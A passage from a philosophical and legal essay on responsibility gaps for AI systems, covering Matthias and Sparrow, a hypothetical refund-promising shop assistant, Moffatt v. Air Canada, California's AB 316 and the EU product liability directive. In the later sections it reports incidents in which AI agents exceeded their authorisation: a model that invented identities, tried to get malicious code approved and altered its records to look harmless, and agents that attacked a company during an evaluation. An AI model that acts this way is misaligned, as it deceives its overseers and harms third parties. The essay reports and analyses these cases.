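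In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Suppose an aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and even if they didn't, Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer didn't control the decision. And we can't punish the machine unless it can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

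Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, which includes some ability to foresee it.
2. The makers and users of some AI systems lack this control over some of the harms that the systems cause.
3. The systems can't bear responsibility themselves.
4. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
5. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

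Sparrow defends the second premise with the stronger claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He also thinks it is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias instead thinks society can't realistically do without learning machines, so morality and law have to find a way to deal with the gap.

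The lowest level of agency hardly affects this argument. Yeast cells probably count as agents by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, but that doesn't make a home brewer less responsible when bottles explode. Flexible goal pursuit gives more support to the second premise, because a system that finds its own means to a goal is harder to predict. Intentional agency also seems to support Sparrow's stronger claim, since the system acts on something like its own reasons. Reflective agency threatens the third premise, because a machine that could understand what it had done and answer for it could be blamed.

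The responsibility gap is therefore most plausible for systems with an intermediate level of agency. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to bear responsibility themselves. But the comparison also weakens his argument, since few of us would blame a commander who gives rifles to twelve-year-olds any less for the villagers they shoot because the children chose where to aim. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of using children and not of each killing, but the commander would still have a great deal to answer for.

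### Risk, consent and control

The most common reply is that people are responsible for taking the risk. Matthias notes that 97% of lifts might work almost perfectly, but says this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. Yet we often blame people for harms they couldn't have predicted in detail. A drunk driver, for example, doesn't know which pedestrian she will hit. To be responsible, the shop only needed to foresee that the assistant might make promises it shouldn't, not the specific promise about a coffee machine.

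Sparrow accepts this reply for artillery, since an officer who orders a long-range attack accepts the risk that some shells will miss. He thinks autonomous weapons are different because they choose their targets, not because they are unpredictable. He notes that a child assassin might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb would. But he admits that the sense in which the machine could have chosen otherwise is "somewhat mysterious". It is hard to see why a machine's bad choice should excuse the officer if an equally likely misfire wouldn't.

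The reply is less helpful if everyone was careful and the risk was worth taking. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Perhaps some harms from AI systems are also accidents, rather than cases in which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody qualifies for it.

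When everyone was careful, a responsibility gap exists only if the machine acted wrongly, rather than merely malfunctioned. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes the ability to act wrongly from the ability to bear responsibility for it, and thinks this distinction helps identify genuine gaps. A machine with only the first ability could commit a wrong for which nobody was to blame. But Semler also argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so aren't agents. If she is right, they can't act wrongly.

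Someone might also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if only this agreement connects her to its actions. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that punishing an officer for something she couldn't control would be unfair, since she would have volunteered. Accepting responsibility in advance works best for accountability. For example, a minister who resigns over a mistake by an official she has never met gives the public someone to hold to account. But accepting responsibility doesn't make the mistake an expression of her character, and she may be unable to explain it.

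People can also be responsible when someone else does the harm. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The employee's agency doesn't excuse the employer. However, negligent hiring is the employer's own fault, so this is another case of taking a bad risk. A better example of answering for another's acts is an employer who hired carefully but is still liable for a clerk's mistake.

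Another reply is that control is missing, but someone is still to blame. Matthias himself says that his argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the human side. People can often regain control. The manager could have required approval for every message that mentioned a refund. If this would have been easy and he didn't bother, he is to blame for his own lack of control. Some philosophers even think that harms from AI typically have too many responsible people rather than too few, which seems to describe the refund case well.

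But control can be impractical or impossible. Matthias discusses a program for diagnosing lung cancer that is meant for places with no expert to check its results. Sparrow expects air combat to become too fast for human approval. He adds that even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI system to identify hostile aircraft. The manager would face the same problem if he approved each reply based on the assistant's own summary of the order.

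Finding someone to blame may also leave other problems unsolved. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes several responsibility gaps and treats Matthias's as a gap in culpability. Even if the manager is plainly at fault, neither he nor anyone else at the shop may be able to explain why the assistant promised a refund to this customer and not to the next one.

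### The refund case at four levels

To see what the assistant's agency changes, we should keep the people's conduct the same. Suppose the developer warned its clients that the model sometimes makes promises to calm angry customers. The manager read the warning and tried the assistant on twenty complaints, all from customers who were within their thirty days. Then he let it send replies without approval and went home for the weekend.

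If the assistant is only a *tool*, the promises are not attributable to it. But the decision to run it unchecked is attributable to the manager, who cared more about an empty queue than about accurate replies. He is answerable for that decision, and the developer is answerable for selling a model with a known fault. The shop is accountable to the customer because she relied on a message sent in its name. The shop can hold the manager to account, but it has a weaker complaint against the developer because the developer gave a warning.

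Now suppose the assistant is a *goal pursuer*. It was trying to close complaints, and would have offered vouchers if refunds had stopped working. The promises are attributable to it only in the thin sense that stealing food is attributable to a bear. It still can't answer for them, because it didn't treat anything as a reason against making them. The manager has slightly more to answer for than before, because he gave it the goal. If he had paid his clerks for each complaint they closed, whatever they promised, he should have expected them to make such promises too.

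As an *intentional agent*, the assistant represented both the policy and the customer's anger, and promised the refund because it gave more weight to the anger. On Shoemaker's view, the promise is attributable to the assistant if this priority is a settled part of its character. The assistant is answerable for the promise only to the extent that it could see the case for passing the complaint to a colleague. It isn't accountable, since it can't appreciate what it has done to anyone. The developer must now also answer for training the assistant to have this priority.

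The manager may have a better excuse here if the assistant understands the policy, because he then has some reason to rely on the assistant as he would on a trained clerk. But his excuse is still weak, because he had read a warning that understanding a policy is different from following it. His excuse would be stronger if the assistant had a good record with late refunds.

Finally, suppose the assistant is a *reflectively unified agent*. It considered whether the thirty-day limit was fair, rejected it, and decided all sixty cases by a principle of its own. The promises are fully attributable to the assistant, and it can answer for them. It is also accountable if it can appreciate why the shop feels betrayed and there is a fair way to sanction it. The shop could then resent the assistant as it might resent a clerk who gave away stock on principle.

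Even so, the manager let it send replies unchecked, and the developer sold an agent with these values as an assistant. They might also have new duties towards it. Sparrow thinks that any machine we could fairly punish would have moral claims on us, so retraining it without considering those claims might be wrong.

| The assistant is | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
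| A tool | Unchecked use: the manager | The manager; the developer for the known fault | The shop to the customer; the manager to the shop; the developer to a lesser extent |
| A goal pursuer | Promises: the assistant, in a thin sense. Unchecked use: the manager | The manager, also for the goal he set; the developer | The same people |
| An intentional agent | Promises: the assistant, on Shoemaker's view. Unchecked use: the manager | The assistant in part; the manager; the developer, also for the priority it trained | The same people |
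| A reflectively unified agent | Promises: the assistant. Unchecked use: the manager | The assistant; the manager; the developer | The same people, and the assistant if it can appreciate the wrong and sanctions would be fair |

Everyone in the table remains partly responsible as the assistant becomes more of an agent. This is partly because we had the people do the same careless things each time. If the developer had instead found no sign of the problem in thousands of tests, and the manager had tried the assistant on plenty of late complaints, both would be much less responsible in every row. Their responsibility depends more on what they knew and could have checked than on what kind of thing the assistant is.

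### If nothing below a unified agent acts

On Korsgaard's view, some of these entries have to be removed, though the last row stays the same. Suppose that in the first three cases the assistant lacks even the unity that instinct gives an animal. Then it didn't do anything, so the promises aren't attributable to it even in a thin sense, and it has nothing to answer for.

Most of the answers about people's responsibility also stay the same. The customer can still hold the shop to its message, the manager still left the assistant unchecked, and the developer still sold a model with a known fault. Sparrow agrees that if a machine has little or no autonomy and anyone is responsible for the outcome, it must be the person who put the machine in a position to cause it.

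The manager does lose the excuse he had in the third case, because he can't say he relied on the assistant's judgement if nobody was exercising any. He may also have something extra to answer for. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, however accurate they are, because this turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour. On this view, the manager's fault is that he arranged things so that nobody made the sixty decisions, rather than that he gave them to a bad decision-maker. This objection seems a little overblown for a refund on a coffee machine, but it would be serious if the assistant were deciding which families to evict.

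Denying that the assistant acts also answers only one of the two versions of the gap argument. Sparrow's version depends on the system being an autonomous agent, so it no longer excuses anyone if there is no agent. Matthias's version still applies, because a process can be impossible to predict without being anyone's action. So someone who rejects AI agency may still have to explain who is responsible when careful people lose control of a system.

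### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Sparrow's stronger claim treats responsibility as if it were a cake. If *s* is the system's share and *p* is the people's share, then

s + p = 1,

and any increase in *s* must reduce *p*. This is a natural way to think about compensation. If a new coffee machine costs £90 and the shop pays £60, the developer owes at most £30, because the customer shouldn't make a profit.

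Several people can each be fully to blame for the same death. A woman who hires someone to kill her husband isn't half as guilty just because the killer is a competent adult, and she wouldn't become less guilty if the killer hired an equally competent assistant.

Other people's choices do sometimes excuse us, which may be why it seems plausible that blame is a fixed amount to be divided. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't normally to blame if the customer stabs someone with it, because the shopkeeper had no reason to expect that. The shopkeeper would be just as innocent if the knife had fallen off a shelf in an earthquake and injured someone, even though there would be no one else to blame. If the customer had announced his plan at the till, the shopkeeper would share the blame, although the customer would be no less of an agent.

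Chan and colleagues reject the fixed sum, saying that calling an autonomous system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They say a system has more agency if people specify less about how it should reach a goal, if it affects the world without human intervention, if it behaves as though it had an objective, and if it plans over longer periods. A program that searches the internet and writes a literature review has more agency in this sense than a search engine. None of this makes the program a moral agent, and they say that moral agency isn't their subject.

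Responsibility doesn't automatically move from people to a system that is more of an agent, but the system's agency can affect how much people are to blame. When people specify less, they may also foresee less, and this can sometimes be an excuse. It's a poor excuse if they could easily have specified more, as the manager could have by telling the assistant to leave every refund to him.

Corporations are a useful test of the fixed-sum view, because we often blame a company and its directors for the same decision. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems with corporations, since both are nonhuman, goal-directed agents that affect society. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible under certain conditions. If so, an AI system's responsibility needn't replace that of the people involved.

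The comparison also casts doubt on Sparrow's claim that we can't punish a machine. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that we punish companies even though a company doesn't experience punishment, so a sanction doesn't always need a target that can suffer. But a fine puts pressure on a company partly because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. If someone fined the assistant, the money would presumably come from the shop.

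List doesn't think the comparison solves every practical problem. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his work, he wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability to someone else. The reply objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by applying rules of group responsibility that we have independent reason to accept. For example, a developer couldn't make a cleaner responsible for its model by having her sign a form.

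In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Sven Nyholm argues that machines can be agents without acting independently. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated kinds of agency, but he thinks they exercise it in collaboration with people, who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. On this view, we should ask which of the people involved were most responsible for the joint activity, so there is much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps.

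Critics reply that working together requires capacities that the machines probably lack. A driver and her car don't agree on a destination the way two friends might. The critics think the person instead uses the machine as an instrument, even if it has some agency of its own. This dispute may matter less for responsibility than it seems, because either way the driver has to answer for how she used the car.

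Nyholm's account is harder to apply when there is little supervision. The manager started the work on Friday and managed it only in the sense that he could have stopped it. If he should have been supervising, his absence is a reason to blame him. But if he had good reason to leave the assistant alone, it's less clear that he and the assistant were acting together on Sunday night.

### Do designers excuse their machines?

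One might think that an AI system can never be responsible, however sophisticated it is, because its designers chose its motives. Courtenage develops this idea by considering manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks all of Y's options except those that harm Z. Y may still be to blame for harming Z, because Y may want to do so anyway. But if X secretly implants the desire to harm Z in Y, Y isn't to blame, even though Y acts on Y's own desire. Philosophers call this kind of manipulation *covert nonconstraining control*.

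Courtenage thinks design does the same thing to a machine, since it determines what the machine seeks and how it chooses. Adding randomness doesn't change this, because the designers also decided that the machine should follow the random result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code doesn't change it either, because the machine would judge any change by standards that came from the original design. Companies also have designers, but Courtenage thinks they avoid the problem because they are made up of people with free will, who can bring in values the founders never had. A machine's users and developers aren't part of the machine in this way.

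In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) gives reasons to resist this argument. He holds that an agent has free will only if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has more than one possible course of action, and those states make the difference to what it does. The agent doesn't need to have controlled how it acquired its character. If we required that, nobody would be responsible for anything. A judge who asks whether someone signed a contract freely doesn't ask whether she chose her upbringing.

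Courtenage could answer that parents don't usually raise a child to carry out a particular task, whereas designers build machines for a purpose. That difference is real, but it may not be the relevant one. Manipulation is disturbing partly because it overrides what the victim already cared about, and a new model has no earlier values to override. It may be more like someone who grew up in a cult, whom we might blame less than other people but not excuse completely.

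Courtenage also sees a possible limit to his argument. A robot might be designed only to make people happy and to learn from happy people how to do so. If it then does something harmful, its design may have influenced it too weakly to excuse the robot. He thinks there could be a threshold beyond which machines are free enough to be responsible, but he doesn't say where it would be.

Language models seem closer to this robot than to a program that only sorts photographs. Developers encourage broad traits such as helpfulness, but a model also learns from a huge amount of text that they didn't write. However, a loose design isn't enough to make something responsible. A model could be designed so loosely that its developers never intended a particular choice, and still be unable to understand a moral objection to that choice, which would put it in the same middle zone as Sparrow's weapons.

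Even if the manipulation argument succeeds, it doesn't excuse the people behind the system. When X implants in someone else a desire to harm Z, we blame X. Courtenage leaves open who is responsible when a machine causes harm, but his comparison suggests that its designers are, at least if they gave it the motive deliberately or should have known what it would lead to. The assistant's developer probably didn't want it to promise late refunds, but the developer did want customers to like the replies and knew that this sometimes led to such promises.

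### Who benefits from calling it an agent?

Even if a system's agency doesn't make people less to blame, companies may benefit from the belief that it does. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that talk of "increasing agency" is convenient for firms that may want to avoid blame for their products. They criticise work by Chan and colleagues for treating agency as a matter of degree, and note that papers from industry figures at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since cited and echoed it.

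Timaite and Castelle also argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, differently in different societies and situations, rather than a property of an individual. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They think researchers should ask when people start treating a model as an agent that they can hold accountable, instead of how much agency it has. They think this could also help regulators decide which systems to license as agents.

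In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) regards AI systems as complex tools whose purposes come from outside the system, and thinks that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them.

The social view is plausible about accountability, since holding someone to account is something people do, but it is less plausible about goal pursuit. Whether the assistant would switch to vouchers if refunds stopped closing complaints depends on the assistant, not on what people call it. The charge against companies is about incentives, so it gives us reason to be suspicious when a company says that its agent acted alone, but it doesn't show whether the agent pursued a goal.

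Chan and colleagues share many of these worries but draw the opposite conclusion. They think that if we assume AI systems can't have agency, we won't notice when we are giving up our own to them. They are responding partly to Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control what their machines do. If the manager thought of the assistant as a fancy mail-merge program, he would check its templates for errors but wouldn't think to look for a tactic it had found for emptying the queue.

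Denying agency can also serve a company's interests. A developer that calls its model "just a tool" can blame the user for whatever happened, as a hammer maker might. So the manager should be wary of both descriptions. If the developer says the assistant acted on its own, he can ask why the developer sold him a system that would do that. The developer may instead say the assistant only did what he asked, but he asked it to follow the refund policy.

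## How do courts, companies and the public assign responsibility in practice?

A Canadian tribunal has decided a dispute much like the one over the coffee machine. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot said that bereaved passengers could get a reduced fare, and that they could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue even if they had already travelled. In fact, the airline didn't accept applications after the journey. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months without getting any money.

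### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. He treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's information was misleading, that the airline was negligent, that it was reasonable to rely on the information, and that relying on it led to a loss. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

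The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for that claim, although the words are his and not the airline's. The airline's argument has little to do with autonomy, since it would apply just as well to a person at a check-in desk. Companies are commonly held responsible for their check-in staff, so proving that the chatbot was as much of an agent as a human clerk wouldn't have helped the airline.

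Rivers thought the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. He didn't need to know what kind of system the chatbot was, and the airline told him nothing about how it worked. The result therefore depended on negligence rather than the system's agency, and a company that could show how thoroughly it had tested its chatbot would at least have had an argument that it wasn't negligent.

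The decision would help the woman with the coffee machine, though perhaps less than she expects. Damages for misrepresentation put people where they would have been if nobody had misled them. Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare, so Rivers awarded the difference between that fare and the bereavement fare. If the shop's assistant had told her the truth, she would have had a broken coffee machine and no refund. To get the refund, she might have to make a different claim, that the message was a promise that bound the shop.

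### California rules out one excuse

California legislators wanted to stop defendants from winning with the argument that Rivers had rejected. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the American privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

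The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defence. Its only example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, and it quotes a BBC article that attributes Rivers's phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline. The committee's staff preferred to rule out the argument early. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, also didn't want to wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories.

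Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the aim but feared that courts would read the bill too broadly and might bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. The final text addresses this concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also expressly allows evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

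Under this compromise, autonomy can still affect who wins. Suppose the customer sues the shop in California for negligence. The shop can't avoid liability by arguing that the assistant made the promise by itself. But it can argue that it tested the assistant on five thousand late complaints, that the assistant handled every one correctly, and that no sensible shop would have expected it to start offering refunds. The more freely a system finds its own means to a goal, the more often a defendant may be able to argue that it had no good reason to expect what the system did.

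However, the shop's excuse in that case is that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, and that excuse would be just as good if an obscure bug in a mail-merge program had caused the harm. The legislators have therefore drawn much the same line as the moral argument about the manager, in which the assistant's agency didn't by itself excuse him.

The law also doesn't help a victim when everyone took proper care. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill doesn't make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence loses if nobody was negligent, as Andreas Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap would lead us to expect.

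### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for some kinds of harm without showing that it was careless, so even a careful company can be liable. The person claiming has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software counts as a product even if people only reach it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*.

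A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

This sentence could apply to Matthias's adaptive lift, which made an executive miss a meeting. Suppose the lift had instead learned to close its doors so quickly that it broke his arm. Under the directive, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software that is still within their control.

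Manufacturers have another defence that sounds more like Matthias's. A company isn't liable if it proves that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. The maker of a neural network might argue that no known test would have revealed the dangerous tendency. It isn't clear how courts will reconcile this defence with the sentence about unexpected behaviour. They could reason that the defect was the lack of a safeguard, such as a minimum closing time for the doors, rather than the particular behaviour the lift learned. It is well known that learning systems sometimes learn the wrong thing, so the need for a safeguard was discoverable even if that behaviour wasn't.

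The directive also helps claimants who can't explain what went wrong. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, a court must presume what the claimant can't prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive gives the example of a claim that would otherwise require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A claim therefore need not fail because nobody can simply look inside a neural network, though the presumption doesn't provide an explanation of what went wrong.

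So the result doesn't depend on whether the product acted, had beliefs, or was unified enough to be an agent. It may depend on the product's capacity to learn, which often appears in profiles of agency. But a greater capacity to learn tends to count against the manufacturer, because the public can reasonably expect a company that sells such a product to have thought about what the product might learn. By contrast, on the view that responsibility is a fixed sum, a more capable machine takes a larger share and leaves the manufacturer with less.

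Several other rules fit badly with the idea that responsibility is a fixed sum. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable, so either may have to pay her the whole amount. She still can't collect twice, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to split the cost. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as the manufacturer, so a shop that presented a licensed assistant as its own might be liable alongside the developer. A warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. The developer's warning about promises weakened the shop's complaint in the refund case, but a similar warning about a physical danger wouldn't necessarily protect the developer from an injured customer's claim.

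### What the directive leaves out

Neither Moffatt nor the woman with the coffee machine could use the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't result from one of these harms. The executive who missed his meeting would get nothing for the lost business, although he would probably get his medical expenses and lost income if the lift had broken his arm. Companies can't claim under the directive.

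This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because much of what they do is send messages, change records and spend money. An assistant that books the wrong flight or sells shares at the wrong price may never injure anyone. People can still sue under national contract or negligence law, but they may then have to prove fault, which the directive would not have required.

Harm during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, even if it had already applied, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation and Hugging Face is a company. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces interviews about European policy by noting that recent incidents with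 AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm before commercial release.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 26 October that members of the European Parliament had split over bringing such rules back. A Green member remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei, one of Jahangir's guests, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again.

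The comparison with a phone charger works better for some harms than others. It's clear without a theory of agency that the maker of an exploding charger should pay, and the same is true for an AI system that burns down a house. It's harder to say what counts as a defect in an assistant that is polite to everyone but gives away its employer's money. That depends on what the employer could reasonably expect, and a shop doesn't expect perfection from its human clerks either.

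Some national legislators have gone further. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation, access to evidence, and a way to sue the liability insurer directly. It also makes it a crime to omit the mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. The crime is a human failure, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the system did anything wrong, or even that it was capable of doing wrong. This rule resembles the moral claim that someone can be to blame for his own lack of control.

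Other countries are moving more slowly. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had taken significant steps to implement the directive, while Spain was still at an early stage. The old and new rules will overlap for about ten years because the old ones continue to apply to older products. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October about treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

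### Should an AI system have legal agency of its own?

All these rules depend on finding a person or company to hold liable. Fourie thinks this may not always be enough. He separates legal agency from moral agency and suggests considering whether a capable AI system might have legal agency alone. If it did, legislators would have to decide which rights, duties and liabilities came with that status.

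Fourie's argument starts from what he calls *instrumental goals*, goals that a system adopts because they help it achieve the goal it was given. He cites a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie takes this as anecdotal evidence that capable systems can do harmful things that nobody told them to do.

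Usually, he says, it will be enough to hold developers, executives or companies responsible. But he thinks it won't be enough if a capable system's behavior is persistent, autonomous and hard to detect, and we can't adequately attribute it to any particular human decision. Legal agency for the system would then be "a possible additional layer" of accountability, though he insists it shouldn't replace the responsibility of developers, owners or deployers. He also notes that some legal systems give animals limited standing in court.

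One objection is that the additional layer may become a replacement, whatever Fourie intends. The California committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against developments that would let those who have profited from AI avoid liability for its harmful consequences. A company might set up a legally separate AI agent with very little money, let it do the risky work, and leave the victims to sue it. Companies can already do something similar with subsidiaries. California's law also lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity". An AI system is currently neither under the law, but if it became a legal agent, defendants might argue that they should pay less because it was partly at fault, which is close to the argument the law was meant to prohibit.

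Fourie could reply that legislators can prevent this, for instance by requiring every AI agent to carry insurance and making its developer liable for anything the insurance didn't cover. But it is then unclear what the system's own liability adds. The victim would be just as well off if the developer had to buy the insurance and nobody treated the system as an agent.

The proposal also seems to underestimate what the law can do without tracing harm to a human decision. Under the European directive, a claimant needs to show that a company's product was defective and harmed her. She needn't identify the engineer who made a mistake, or show that anyone made one. So the lack of a particular human decision that explains what a system did isn't a good enough reason to make the system liable. The directive has gaps, including lost money and testing, but legislators could fill them by extending companies'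 liability.

Granting AI systems legal agency would also require deciding what counts as one agent. When a company signs a lease, a public register identifies it, and it has officers and a bank account. But if sixty instances of a model each made one promise, a court would have to know whether it was dealing with one legal agent or sixty. Legislators could settle this by requiring registration, as they do for companies, and there is no philosophical obstacle to that. But Fourie considers legal agency because some behaviour is hard for people to detect and steer, and a system that is hard to detect is also hard to register, sue or fine.

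Fourie acknowledges that deciding how to hold such agents accountable and what rights to give them would be difficult. His distinction is still useful because a legislature could grant an AI system legal agency without taking any position on whether it can do wrong. The best case for doing so might be quite different from his. For example, if AI agents routinely negotiated with one another, it might be convenient to let them make contracts up to some limit. Even then, treating each agent as a representative of the company that runs it might work equally well.

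### How companies describe incidents and answer for them

Companies may describe an incident one way to their customers and another way to a court. Before the Air Canada dispute reached the tribunal, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This is how people talk about a faulty product. The airline compared the chatbot to its agents and servants, and denied liability for any of them, only when Moffatt claimed compensation.

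Reports on the behaviour of AI agents tend to make the model the subject of every verb. In Fourie's account of the Mythos 5 case, the model researched people, invented identities and concealed what it had done. This wording is useful because it shows that the behaviour served a goal and changed when someone got in the way. A report that said only that the software had malfunctioned would leave out this information, the most useful part. Engineers and other companies that might be targets need it to prevent the same thing from happening again.

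But such a report can describe accurately what the model did and include very little about who should answer for it. Fourie makes this complaint about security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In his view, nobody has attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests. A fuller report would describe people's choices in as much detail as the model's. It would explain who approved the test, what they knew about the model's earlier behaviour, and why the barriers around it failed.

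Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the character the company intends its models to have, says that Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. Anthropic also accepts full responsibility for its own actions in creating Claude. These two statements are compatible if one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's, just as parents can teach a child to apologise without implying that they have nothing to apologise for.

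It is less clear what it can mean for the model to own a mistake. In the refund case, an assistant with this character might notice that it had promised a late refund, tell the manager, and write to the customer before she threw her machine away. That would be valuable whether or not the assistant was answerable for the promise in any deep sense. But it could learn from the mistake only through notes or further training. If the model has learned to accept blame gracefully, its acceptance is weak evidence that it deserves blame. A good apology from the assistant is also no reason for the customer to expect less from the shop.

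The terms of a company's contracts may matter more than how it describes its systems. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes, and that the European directive won't change this because it doesn't cover lost money. The bank can make customers pay even if it regards the agent as a mere tool rather than an autonomous actor. So a law against blaming the AI, such as California's, would miss much of what companies do to limit their liability.

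### Whom do people blame?

Ordinary people think about AI systems in different ways, and their answers seem to depend on what researchers tell them. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) asked people about fictional AI robots. Respondents mostly didn't regard the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible.

An earlier experiment suggests that a system's apparent abilities can change this. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart asked people about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new kind of fertiliser. They described the system's abilities differently to different groups. Participants were willing to say that the system knew about the risk, especially if it sounded sophisticated, and those who thought it knew were more willing to blame it. The results also suggested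 that participants moved some of the blame from the human user to the system as the system became more sophisticated.

This looks like the fixed-sum view, but it could have a more reasonable explanation. If a system is very sophisticated, the user may have had better grounds for trusting it, in which case he really is less to blame. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the system's sophistication while telling participants exactly what the user knew and could have checked. It would also matter whether participants rated each party's blame separately or divided a hundred points between the parties, because dividing points forces them to treat blame as a fixed sum.

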